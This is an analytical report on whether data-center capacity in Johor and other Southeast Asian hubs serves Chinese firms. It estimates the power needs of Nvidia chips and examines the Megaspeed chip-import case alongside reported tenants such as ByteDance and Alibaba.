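If an inspector treated the US average of 60 MW per million people as local demand everywhere, about 60% of Ireland's data-center consumption would count as surplus, as would roughly 70% of Johor's and 86% of Virginia's. A test that flags Johor on this basis would also flag Ireland, and would flag Virginia more strongly.

The comparison is limited because Ireland and Virginia are known for exporting computing, so they don't show how common a large surplus is in ordinary places. Both also grew largely around American cloud companies, whereas ByteDance has been a major customer in Johor from early on. Ireland has Chinese companies too, though, since TikTok keeps European users' data in Dublin. Still, the comparison shows that serving foreigners is a normal business for a data-center hub. AMRO treats computing for customers abroad as a service export that Malaysia should try to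 expand, and cites Ireland and Singapore as examples to learn from.

Epoch AI points out that distance to users matters little for AI, so even a large surplus of AI computing in Johor would be compatible with users in China, California or Indonesia.

### Chinese customers or everyone else

Those who think Chinese customers explain the surplus point first to weak local demand. Joe Gao, a board member of a firm that invests in Chinese AI businesses aimed at Southeast Asia, told The Star that Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand have limited demand for such large investments in high-end computing. He called Chinese companies the main clients of data centers in Malaysia and the region. Peter Wu, chief executive of Taiwan AI Cloud, told Nikkei Asia that Malaysia had "not much domestic demand for GPUs" (AI chips) and few projects by its own government or companies. Dedi Iskandar, datacenterHawk's regional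 director, said some of Johor's growth lacked a strong basis in local demand.

But Wu thought the growth came from cloud companies looking for a cost-effective location, as they always had. In The Star's article, the chairman of a Malaysian technology trade association said running a data center costs 30% less in Malaysia than in Singapore. American and Japanese companies have the same reason to want that saving as Chinese ones.

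Operators and officials emphasize the variety of customers. The Star's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access*, a Reuters story, lists Microsoft, Amazon and Google alongside Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba as investors, and cites good prospects for local AI demand as one attraction. Shun Endo, who heads data-center capital markets for Asia Pacific at the property firm CBRE, told Nikkei Asia that Johor was growing mainly because of spillover from Singapore. Robert Cheng of BofA Global Research thought the world still had too little computing power. If so, a new data center could find customers almost anywhere.

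A Malaysian operator doesn't want its banks or the US government to see it as a supplier of computing to Chinese companies, while an investor in Chinese AI companies may want to emphasize their importance as customers. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because hardly anyone claims that Malaysians will use most of Johor's data centers. They mostly disagree about how many of the foreign customers are Chinese, and subtracting local demand from capacity can't settle that.

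Garcia Herrero, an economist, uses what she knows about each data center's owners and tenants instead of subtracting local demand from capacity. She estimates that 32% of operating capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China. The share would be 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese, so the tenants she can't identify account for about 31%. The remaining 37% has no known Chinese link. If the unknown tenants were Chinese as often as the known ones, the total would be about 46%.

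For Malaysia alone, she puts the China-linked share above 45%. If that share applied in Johor, about 500 MW there would be China-linked, and the surplus calculation, whose midpoint was zero, could miss all of it. Her estimate is better evidence of Chinese users than a surplus is, but it does not count them directly. Her categories include ownership as well as tenancy, so a Chinese-founded operator's hall with an American tenant may count as China-linked.

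Surplus capacity is an even weaker measure of restricted AI computing than of Chinese use. Many Chinese firms first came to Malaysia to store data from their overseas video, social media and shopping services, according to The Star. Even if the entire surplus served Chinese users, an analyst would still have to find out what the computers were doing.

### How much a surplus should change the odds

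The weight of a clue depends on how often it appears when the suspicion is false. Suppose, with purely hypothetical numbers, that 40 of 100 campuses in hubs like Johor have a Chinese tenant, and that capacity exceeds local demand at 95% of those 40 and at 80% of the other 60, because American and regional customers also create surpluses.

| | Surplus | No surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese tenant | 38 | 2 | 40 |
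| No Chinese tenant | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

Of the 86 campuses with a surplus, 38 (44%) have a Chinese tenant. An investigator would have guessed 40% before looking at the surplus. Finding a surplus, which requires measuring cooling towers and estimating demand, therefore raises the probability of a Chinese tenant by four percentage points.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. It multiplies the odds that the suspicion is true by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. A probability of 40% is odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. The likelihood ratio for a surplus is 95% ÷ 80%, or about 1.19. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.79, or a probability of 44%.

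The investigator might also find evidence about the tenant, such as a lease that names a Chinese company's subsidiary. If such evidence is five times as likely when the tenant is Chinese, this one modest piece of evidence raises the odds from 0.79 to 3.96 and the probability to about 80%, a much larger increase than the surplus produced.

The factor of five applies in full only if the new evidence is independent of the surplus. If a reporter suspects Chinese use because the campus is too big for Malaysia, the article repeats the first clue. Likewise, if two articles rely on the same unnamed official, the second repeats the first.

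Finding no surplus would be more informative. Only 2 of the 14 campuses without one have a Chinese tenant, so the probability would fall from 40% to 14%. If an operator could show that Malaysian banks, hospitals and government offices used most of its halls, that would be good evidence that no Chinese company was the main tenant. Outsiders can rarely show this, for the same reason that they can't measure local demand well.

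The conclusion is sensitive to the assumed 80%. If only 20% of campuses without Chinese tenants had a surplus, the likelihood ratio would be 4.75 and the probability would rise from 40% to 76%. A surplus is strong evidence only if data centers without Chinese customers rarely serve foreigners, and Ireland, Virginia and Singapore suggest that they often do. The starting figure of 40% is also uncertain, but it lies between Garcia Herrero's 32% and 63%, so it is at least plausible for the region.

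### What the new US rule could reveal

The US restrictions of November 2026 could give a better estimate of Chinese demand than subtracting local demand from capacity does. If Chinese companies have to give up advanced chips in Johor, their departure should be detectable. Caixin reports that S&P expects some Johor operators will have to look for new customers, because Chinese companies rent many of the data centers there. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) warns that the rule could put projects that depend on Chinese demand at risk.

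If 200 MW came back onto the market, about 18% of Johor's operating capacity would be empty, bringing its vacancy rate closer to those of Bangkok and Jakarta. But vacancy could stay low for a while, because tenants on take-or-pay contracts may keep paying for halls they no longer use. Electricity use should fall sooner. A drop of 100 MW or more in Tenaga's quarterly total after February 2027, when the grace period for existing services ends, would be hard to explain by weather or routine maintenance.

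Garcia Herrero suggests watching chip rental prices, Malaysia's server imports, canceled leases, and whether American cloud companies take over the space. An American takeover could conceal the Chinese share, since a hall that changes hands quickly may draw the same power as before. Trump's plan to keep US companies' data centers at home could instead add to the vacancies. If American and Chinese customers both pulled back in 2027, the amount of empty space would show how much Johor had depended on foreign customers, but that total alone would not show which ones had left.

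## Comparing chip imports with the capacity to run them: the Megaspeed case

Estimates of local demand are too uncertain to show who uses Johor's data centers, but an investigator can check a single company without them by comparing the chips it imported with the power it has to run them. The best-documented case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing and had reportedly imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips into Malaysia and Indonesia by November 2025.

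### The balance

power gap = IT power the imported chips need − IT power in the company's known halls

If the gap is positive, the company has imported more chips than its known halls can run. For example, 50,000 H100s need about 72 MW, counting their share of servers and networking. If their owner rents only 50 MW, about 15,500 of them must be somewhere else or switched off. The extra chips may be in storage, in unreported halls, or with another company, in China or elsewhere. If the gap is negative, the company has spare space or chips that are missing from the import records.

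A gap near zero is reassuring only if someone has also checked that the halls are working, because a company could rent enough power for all its chips and still send them away. The two sides of the balance also have to cover the same things:

| What must match | How it goes wrong | Example from Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Chips arrive before the halls are ready | Most of its newest chips arrived by mid-2025, but one 100 MW site was due only in 2026 |
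| Chip types and units | An order may count chips, eight-chip servers or 72-chip racks | Its records seem to use "modules" for both servers and racks |
| Subsidiaries | Several companies import for one group, or sell to each other | An internal deal for 200 servers could make 1,600 chips count twice |
| Leased halls | The same hall appears under two landlords' names | A lease with GDS may be the one with DayOne, GDS's former overseas business |
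| Countries | Customs data leave out some of the group's sites | Its Thai unit planned 85 racks in Bangkok |

### 136,000 chips in megawatts

The import figure comes from a December 2025 Bloomberg investigation, summarized in *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. Bloomberg counted at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware in Malaysian and Indonesian customs records from Megaspeed's launch in 2023 to November 2025. More than half of the chips were Blackwells, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect.

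An H100 or H200 needs about 1.45 kilowatts of IT power. Epoch AI's figures for DayOne's Nusajaya campus imply 1.8 to 1.9 kilowatts for a B300. Nvidia expects Firmus's planned 360 MW campus on Batam to hold up to 170,000 chips, or 2.1 kilowatts each. The American Bazaar reports that a planned data center in Taiwan will draw about 16 MW for some 7,000 GB300 chips, or 2.3 kilowatts each. These two per-chip figures probably include cooling. At a PUE of 1.25, they correspond to 1.7 and 1.8 kilowatts of IT power.

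The 136,000 chips would need 197 MW if they were all H100s, or 272 MW at 2 kilowatts each. Slightly more than half are Blackwells, so the most likely figure is around 230 MW of IT power, or 290 to 320 MW for the whole facilities.

At typical use, those facilities would draw about 175 to 255 MW. All the data centers in Peninsular Malaysia together drew 710 MW in September 2025, so Megaspeed would have accounted for a quarter to a third of the total if all its chips had been running there. Some of the chips were in Indonesia, but the amount is still large enough to raise doubt that all of them were switched on.

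### The halls Megaspeed rented

*Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, had allocated 68.4 MW in Malaysia to Megaspeed. DayOne leased another 18 MW to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary.

In December 2026, Reuters revealed more leases when it published details of 110 entries from Megaspeed's internal records for 2024 and 2025. *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (The Straits Times, 2026), which carries the Reuters story, describes a May 2025 entry that covers 96 MW from YTL for seven years. It also describes an August entry for a proposed 100 MW site from the company Computility, due in two phases during 2026.

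| Halls counted | IT power | Compared with the 200–270 MW needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge and DayOne | 86 MW | 114–184 MW short |
| The same, plus YTL | 182 MW | 18–88 MW short |
| The same, plus Computility | 282 MW | 12–82 MW to spare |

The result depends mostly on whether YTL's halls were ready by November 2025, which the records don't show. Computility's site can't have provided capacity by then, since it was due in 2026 and may never have gone beyond a proposal. The table is also based on the assumptions that the leases are for IT power, as is usual, and that Bridge's space was finished.

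This capacity count leaves out some smaller sites. Megaspeed's records include a $66 million lease with GDS and a $53 million lease with a company called Brightray. If these cost as much per megawatt as YTL's halls and also ran for seven years, together they would add about 13 MW, unless the GDS lease covers the 18 MW already counted under DayOne. An Indonesian project for 625 "systems" would probably need under 10 MW if each system is an eight-chip server.

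The 86 MW at Bridge and DayOne would have been roughly enough for Megaspeed's older chips. Fewer than 68,000 of its imports were H100s and similar models, which together need less than 99 MW. The gap between imports and capacity therefore comes mostly from the Blackwells.

Outsiders could see much less in 2025. That December, Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* reported that US officials had noticed a discrepancy between Megaspeed's imports and its disclosed data centers. Megaspeed's website advertises two data centers. The YTL contract shrinks the discrepancy considerably, so at least part of it may have come from leases that nobody had reported yet.

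### What inspectors and Nvidia saw

*The New York Times* investigated Megaspeed two months before Bloomberg did. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the investigation, BIS officials visited a Megaspeed site in Malaysia in late 2024 and found Nvidia servers still sealed in shipping crates when they should have been running. Reporters also found a nearly empty office in Singapore and a small storefront in Malaysia with no engineers. US Senator Cotton (2025) cited the investigation in a letter asking the Commerce Secretary about chip diversion.

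The crated servers fit either explanation, because a company would have no reason to unpack them if it planned to ship them on to China or if its data hall wasn't ready. The visit also took place before Megaspeed bought most of its Blackwells, so it can't show what happened to those chips. Empty offices are even weaker evidence, because a company that rents halls from others can keep its technicians in those halls.

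Megaspeed's accounts suggest that much of its hardware was idle in 2024. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) reports that the company's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, while revenue reached $294 million. If a chip rented for $2 to $3 an hour, that revenue would require only 11,000 to 17,000 chips running all year. However, many of the servers may have arrived late in the year.

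Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed's data centers give the most useful count. Its staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells there, according to inventory details that US officials received, as described in the summary of Bloomberg's report. If "a few thousand" means 5,000, at least 63,000 Blackwells were elsewhere. According to Epoch AI, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centers held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported.

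An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that the company had also inspected separate warehouses and that the hardware had not gone to China. The official would not say whether the number of chips in the warehouses matched the number missing from the data centers. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia said its visits had confirmed that the chips were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again.

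A warehouse could easily have held the 63,000 chips, which would fill 875 standard racks of 72. If each crated rack takes up 2 square meters, the racks would cover 1,750 square meters, about a quarter of a football pitch. Chips in storage would use no electricity and need no cooling, so neither satellite images nor grid records would show them.

But leaving chips in storage is expensive. At the average price in the customs records, about $34,000 per chip including its share of the server, 63,000 chips cost over $2 billion. If they lose their value evenly over five years, they would lose more than $200 million during six months in a warehouse. A company that rushed to buy before a licensing deadline might accept that loss, but is unlikely to accept it for long.

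"Substantially all" also leaves room for a serious loss. If 2% of the 136,000 chips were missing, about 2,700 chips worth some $90 million would be gone. A visit also shows only where chips are on that day. Tom's Hardware notes that in other cases smugglers removed the chips from servers after an inspection. To catch this, inspectors would have to check serial numbers and then check the same ones on a later visit.

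### Alibaba's orders

Alibaba seems to have been Megaspeed's main customer. Bloomberg found that it rented Nvidia chips from Megaspeed at many sites in Southeast Asia. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, appears repeatedly in the records Reuters reviewed.

AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) puts the contracts in Megaspeed's records at US$13.3 billion. That sum includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping deals. Dividing it by the price of a chip would give about 390,000 chips, nearly three times the customs count.

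In March 2025, two individual entries recorded refundable deposits from Apex, one of $2.12 billion for 615 "modules" and one of $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both work out to about $3.45 million per unit. In July, Speedmatrix agreed to pay $3.23 million each for 249 GB300 modules, which is about right for a full rack of 72 chips. The units in the March entries are therefore probably racks too, and 1,055 racks would hold about 76,000 chips, or 56% of Megaspeed's imports. This fits Bloomberg's finding that more than half of the imports were Blackwells.

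The largest orders for older servers on Reuters' list add up to about 53,500 chips, at eight per server. Adding the 76,000 Blackwells gives roughly 129,000, or 147,000 if the 249 GB300 racks are extra. The customs count of 136,000 falls between these totals. Reuters couldn't establish which orders suppliers had filled, and one March entry may have replaced the other, but the match suggests that most of the hardware arrived.

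Some purchases also seem to match particular Alibaba contracts:

| Hardware Speedmatrix ordered | Computing Apex agreed to rent |
|---|---|
| 2,248 H200 servers for $547 million | 2,248 "modules" for $445 million |
| 249 GB300 racks for $804 million | 44,820 petaflops for $1.1 billion, due by 28 February 2026 |

The second match is in computing power. Dividing 44,820 petaflops (a petaflop here is 1,000 trillion operations per second) by 249 racks gives exactly 180 petaflops per rack, the peak rate of 72 Blackwells at 16-bit work. It looks very much as if Megaspeed bought these racks to fill Apex's order.

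BIS could argue that hardware bought to order for Apex, with deposits as large as its price, was not an ordinary rental. In that case, the supplier would have needed a license even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. Reuters couldn't determine whether anyone had obtained the necessary licenses.

The contracts give Megaspeed an ordinary commercial reason to own so many chips. They also make long storage harder to explain, since Alibaba had committed $3.6 billion and presumably wanted computing for it. But a customer in China that had spent that much might have preferred to have the chips in China.

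### Blackwells in Shanghai

Megaspeed described its business differently to different audiences. In 2024 it circulated a Mandarin presentation claiming it had built its largest computing cluster in an unnamed "specific area". Bloomberg found a Chinese company with the same branding advertising jobs near a Shanghai data center to work on restricted Nvidia chips. If the cluster was in Shanghai, it must have contained older chips, because most of the Blackwells arrived only in 2025.

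In November 2026 Bloomberg found evidence of Blackwell chips in Shanghai too. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that the equipment at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data center linked to Megaspeed's former chief executive, included a GB300 rack. *Технологія Nvidia Blackwell, що використовується на китайському майданчику, пов'язана з Еліс Хуан* (Сизов, 2026) reports that a Shanghai company called Shuoyao offered the rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million), in a filing that includes the rack's serial number. It also reports that a second company described a GB200 server at the site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025.

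A serial number in a loan filing is much better evidence of diversion than a power gap because it places a particular machine in China, but it doesn't connect that machine to Megaspeed's imports. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* that Bloomberg traced the rack to the server maker Gigabyte, whereas the largest orders in Megaspeed's records went to Aivres, a Californian company linked to the Chinese server maker Inspur. Shuoyao calls its ties with Megaspeed "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

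The scale is also very different, since one rack holds 72 chips, about 0.05% of Megaspeed's imports. The loan is about four times the price Speedmatrix paid for such a rack, so the bank may have been relying on more than one rack, or on a much higher price in China.

C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data for signs of diversion. *Covert Compute* (C4ADS, 2026) identifies 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also reports that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. Its only finding on Megaspeed is that the company has a web of owners who "may have ties" to China.

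The 50 shipments are worth 0.3% as much as Megaspeed's imports. The trade data offer no direct support for the idea that tens of thousands of Megaspeed's chips went to China. But they don't show that large-scale diversion is rare either, because a competent smuggler wouldn't describe the chips correctly on a customs form, and C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

### After the landlords withdrew

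Bridge told its lenders in February 2026 that Megaspeed would no longer occupy its campus and that another cloud provider would take over the 68.4 MW. It gave no reason. DayOne began talks with its own lenders about dropping Speedmatrix on 24 November, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

These decisions may have widened the gap between Megaspeed's chip imports and its capacity to run them. Bridge's 68.4 MW could run about 47,000 H100s. If Megaspeed's chips were in those halls, someone had to move them, sell them or leave them for the new tenant. If Megaspeed never filled the halls, the gap in 2025 was larger than the table suggests. Bridge has not said publicly which happened.

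Removing a suspicious tenant reduces a landlord's legal risk, but investigators may lose track of the hardware because they can no longer use the lease to identify which building it is in.

### Replies and investigations

Megaspeed told Bloomberg in 2025 that it operated from Singapore and followed all applicable rules, including US export controls. On 12 November 2026, it said in a statement that it had cooperated with BIS inspections and had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. A census is the right way to settle the matter, as long as the firm checks serial numbers against the suppliers' records and lets BIS see the results.

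Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion, that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, and that its services were permitted. After Reuters published the internal records, Nvidia replied that its "policy is to comply" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*).

US authorities have since described Nvidia as more cautious. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) summarizes a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments on 17 November. Investigators opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. Nvidia was therefore publicly vouching for the chips' location five months after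 it stopped selling to Megaspeed.

Hardware kept coming anyway. Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300 racks in July 2025, and customs records show another batch of Blackwell chips arriving in November. Nvidia sells mostly through other companies, which may have been delivering existing stock or filling earlier orders.

The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four related companies to the Entity List in late November. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion without saying that any took place. Singapore's police have been investigating possible breaches of domestic law since October 2025, and the home affairs ministry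 confirmed a year later that the case was still open. Malaysia's trade ministry said in late 2025 that it had no clear evidence of violations. As of early December 2026, no charges against Megaspeed seem to have been made public.

Much of the press coverage of Megaspeed concerns personal allegations that have no bearing on the number of chips.

### What could explain the mismatch

Megaspeed almost certainly wasn't running all its chips in its known data centers in late 2025. Nvidia's count of the Blackwells is stronger evidence for this than the power calculation, which doesn't prove it alone. With YTL's halls included, the power gap could be as small as 18 MW, which is within the likely error. Nvidia's count also means that remote use by Alibaba can't account for all the chips at that time, regardless of the contract terms.

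| Explanation | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Crates in 2024, Nvidia's warehouse visits, the rush to buy before May 2025 | Expensive, and Alibaba was waiting for the computing |
| Unreported halls outside China | The YTL lease stayed out of the import comparison in 2025 | Nvidia should have known about them |
| Sale or transfer to another company in the region | Megaspeed's units traded servers with each other | No known outside buyer |
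| Shipment to China | Blackwells at the linked Shanghai site | Only a few machines found, and no link to Megaspeed's imports |
| Errors in the customs count | Servers, racks and internal sales are easy to miscount | The purchase records give a similar total |

Several of these explanations are probably true at once. Storage seems the best one for most of the missing Blackwells in mid-2025. Megaspeed signed for YTL's 96 MW, enough to run about 50,000 Blackwells, in the same month its buying rush ended. An inspector would have seen much the same thing whether a company was storing chips for unfinished halls or waiting for a chance to smuggle them.

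By December 2026 that explanation is harder to accept for any chips still idle, since they would have been unused for about 18 months. If the Blackwells went into YTL's halls, the site should now draw roughly 80 to 105 MW, including cooling. The peninsula's total load grew by 344 MW between September 2025 and March 2026, which is enough to include such an increase, but the national figures can't show where it happened. YTL and Tenaga could check the site's meter. If it shows only 10 or 20 MW, investigators should ask Megaspeed where the other chips are.

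## Known Chinese tenants in Johor, Batam and other hubs as a test of the signal

Besides Megaspeed's customers, the press has named several Chinese companies that rent or plan to rent computing in Southeast Asia. These cases can test whether satellite images or power records would have revealed the tenant before a journalist or a filing did. Two figures from Garcia Herrero imply that about 15% of the computing Chinese companies use is in the region. She cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that computing rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026, and she puts two-thirds of the overseas demand in Southeast Asia.

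### ByteDance's 36,000 chips in Malaysia

In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance would use a cluster of about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, Aolani Cloud would own and run the cluster and buy its 500 racks, worth around $2.5 billion, from the server maker Aivres. ByteDance wanted the computing for AI research and development outside China, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia*.

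The cluster's 500 racks are of a type usually rated at about 120 kilowatts each, so they need 60 MW, or 68 MW with separate network equipment. A comparison with Oracle's first two buildings on Batam gives a similar figure. Epoch AI estimates that those buildings have 40,000 H100-equivalents and 33 MW of power. ByteDance's B200s are equivalent to 82,000 to 91,000 H100s, which would need 68 to 75 MW at the same ratio. So the cluster probably needs 60 to 75 MW of IT power, or 75 to 105 MW for the whole facility. At typical use, the facility would draw 45 to 84 MW.

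An analyst could easily see and measure ByteDance's cluster if it had a campus to itself, but nobody seems to have published its address, and it would fit inside any of several existing campuses in Malaysia. YTL's park in Johor will eventually have 605 MW, according to The Star, enough for at least eight such clusters. National electricity figures don't help either, because the load of all the peninsula's data centers rose by 204 MW between December 2025 and March 2026. That total would look normal whether or not the cluster started up in those months.

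ByteDance's earlier tenancy was even harder to see. Aolani had been leasing it H100 servers in Malaysia since February 2025, and in March 2026 all of Aolani's hardware was worth about $100 million. At roughly $30,000 per chip, the price Megaspeed's Malaysian unit agreed to pay for H200 servers, that would be about 3,300 chips drawing 5 MW. The smallest site that software can reliably find is twice that size. Yet 3,300 chips would provide more than four times the computing that the United States now lets a data center supply to Chinese companies without a license.

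The reports leave some doubt about whose cluster it is. Tom's Hardware says it isn't clear who is paying for Aolani's expansion, and The Online Citizen describes ByteDance as coordinating the deployment. Aolani says its customers neither own the chips nor have claims over them, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. The distinction matters because BIS has long required a license for chips *for* a Chinese-headquartered company. Nvidia said the export rules allowed such clouds by design, and in March 2026 it was probably right about ordinary rentals. The full cluster would be more than 100 times the licensing threshold under the November rule.

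Nvidia's limit on Chinese business is harder to reconcile with the plan. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that Nvidia makes its cloud partners cap their Chinese business at 49% of the services they offer. If Aolani added $2.5 billion of hardware for ByteDance to the $100 million it already had, ByteDance would account for at least 96% of the total. Aolani may have been expecting other large customers, or Nvidia may not count ByteDance's foreign subsidiaries as Chinese. The cap could also be newer than the deal.

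### Other tenants in Malaysia

ByteDance's presence in Johor was never much of a secret. In 2022 it helped launch the first phase of a data-center complex there, with three buildings on more than 15 hectares, according to The Star. Anyone could have watched the construction in free Sentinel-2 images, where a site that size covers about 1,500 pixels, but they would have learned the tenant's name from the launch.

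DayOne's campuses in Johor are a better test, because the tenant's name took longer to become public. Builders began clearing land for the newer part of Nusajaya in June 2023. In July 2025, Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan* (2025) described ByteDance as DayOne's largest customer, and DayOne's prospectus supported this 15 months later. Satellite images could have shown the construction for two years before Bloomberg's report, but nothing in them would have pointed to ByteDance.

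Bridge Data Centres, the other big operator with close ties to ByteDance, is less well documented. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Bridge wants to increase a loan to $6.6 billion for Malaysian data centers whose users include ByteDance. At Epoch AI's construction costs for Nusajaya, the full loan would pay for about 530 MW of capacity, excluding servers, though some of it may refinance older debt. Garcia Herrero estimates that Bridge and DayOne together hold 35% of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators.

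Bridge also shows that a data center can switch tenants with little change to the building. The cloud provider Zenlayer replaced Megaspeed at Bridge's Malaysian campus, according to *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026). The 68.4 MW involved is nearly as much as Oracle's whole campus on Batam, but a new tenant doesn't need different cooling towers or a different substation.

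Alibaba rents from Digital Halo, an operator backed by the Swiss investment firm Partners Group. Faisal reports that Digital Halo's Malaysian data center serves Alibaba and other customers, and that the company is seeking a $372 million loan. At the same construction costs, the loan would pay for about 30 MW, but the site could be larger if shareholders paid for part of it.

Chinese banks have also lent to ByteDance directly. Garcia Herrero finds that 15 of them pledged $18.9 billion, or 64%, of a loan reportedly meant for data centers in Southeast Asia. The whole loan would be about $29.5 billion, enough to build and equip roughly 780 MW at Nusajaya's costs. ByteDance would need a US license to own advanced chips itself, so it may plan to spend more of the money on buildings. Either way, the loan is better evidence of ByteDance's ambitions in the region than any image of a construction site.

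Malaysia doesn't require data centers to disclose their end users. Teoh reports an industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 GW serves the Chinese market, which fits Garcia Herrero's figure of more than 45%. The two estimates may rely on the same handful of well-known tenants.

### Indonesia

The best-reported Indonesian case is much smaller. The Wall Street Journal traced 32 racks with about 2,300 Blackwell chips from Aivres to the telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, which paid around $100 million for them, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. An AI company in Shanghai used the chips.

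PC Gamer says the chips made their way to China. But Indosat reportedly bought them only after securing the Shanghai customer. That looks more like a rental than a shipment, since a telecom company can rent out computing without moving the servers. Only a shipment to China would clearly have needed a US license.

The 32 racks would need 4 to 5 MW if they were running in Indonesia and nothing if they had left, so power data could in principle help tell the two apart, but a load that small wouldn't stand out on a national grid. An inspector with Indosat's address and access to the meter could settle the question quickly, while someone searching Indonesia with satellite images probably wouldn't find the building.

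The price also shows that spending is an unreliable guide to the number of chips. Indosat paid about $3.1 million per rack, while ByteDance's Malaysian cluster reportedly cost $2.5 billion, or $5 million for each of its 500 racks. The higher figure may include networking and storage. An analyst who knew only the $2.5 billion total and used Indosat's price would have estimated about 800 racks.

ByteDance was also considering more than 7,000 B200s at an Indonesian data center, according to Tom's Hardware. The chips would need about 12 to 15 MW. It isn't clear whether the deal went ahead.

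### Batam

Batam seems to have no confirmed Chinese tenant. The best-documented tenant there is an American company, Oracle, whose Nongsa campus DayOne built. Builders cleared the land in July 2022, and Oracle announced its cloud region there in May 2025. In between, DayOne described the customer only as a "leading global tech company". Images from those three years would have shown a data center under construction, but not who the customer was.

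Bloomberg reported that Oracle would be the sole tenant on plots at Nongsa that could support at least 120 MW. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, credit Oracle's business with ByteDance for making Johor the world's second-largest AI hub, and expected the partnership to spread to many other countries. Oracle could rent some of the Nongsa capacity to ByteDance, but no public evidence shows that it does.

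The newer projects on Batam don't have confirmed Chinese tenants either:

- The Chinese company RangeIDC plans to invest $5 billion in a 30-hectare AI campus at Nongsa and already has a power agreement with PLN Batam, according to w.media's *China firm to invest US$ 5 billion in AI data center* (2026). At Nusajaya's costs, the money would pay for about 400 MW of buildings, or 130 MW with servers. RangeIDC's origin makes Chinese tenants plausible but not certain. DayOne, a Singapore company that grew out of a Chinese one, has an American tenant in the same district.
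- DayOne's second campus, at Kabil, is meant for AI computing, according to The Jakarta Post's *BP Batam, PLN sign deal to power city's second hyperscale data center* (2026). The power contract identifies PLN Batam's customer, which is DayOne.
- Firmus's 360 MW campus will have several tenants and should open in early 2027, according to BTW Media's *Firmus and DayOne build Nvidia-backed Batam AI campus*. Meta is reportedly the main one.

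### Thailand and South Korea

In Thailand, ByteDance is again the best-known tenant. The Information included Thai capacity in the 838 MW that ByteDance had committed to rent from DayOne, but gave no separate figure for Thailand. Garcia Herrero estimates that more than 45% of Thai capacity has links to China, but few individual deals are public. 中财网's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, says that a fund withdrew from a $300 million loan to a Thai data center after the US rule, but doesn't name the tenant.

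In South Korea, a tenant's name became public before the project had financing. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the Californian cloud company PaleBlueDot is seeking about $600 million for a site meant to serve Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. If PaleBlueDot spent all of it on Blackwell racks at $3.1 million to $5 million each, it would get 120 to 190 racks, which need roughly 15 to 30 MW. Lenders are asking whether the site needs a US license. Satellite images can't confirm the tenancy because it exists only in a loan proposal.

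### Campuses with American users

Oracle's campus and ByteDance's Malaysian cluster make a good comparison because they are almost the same size. DayOne, which operates the Nusajaya campus, also operates Oracle's.

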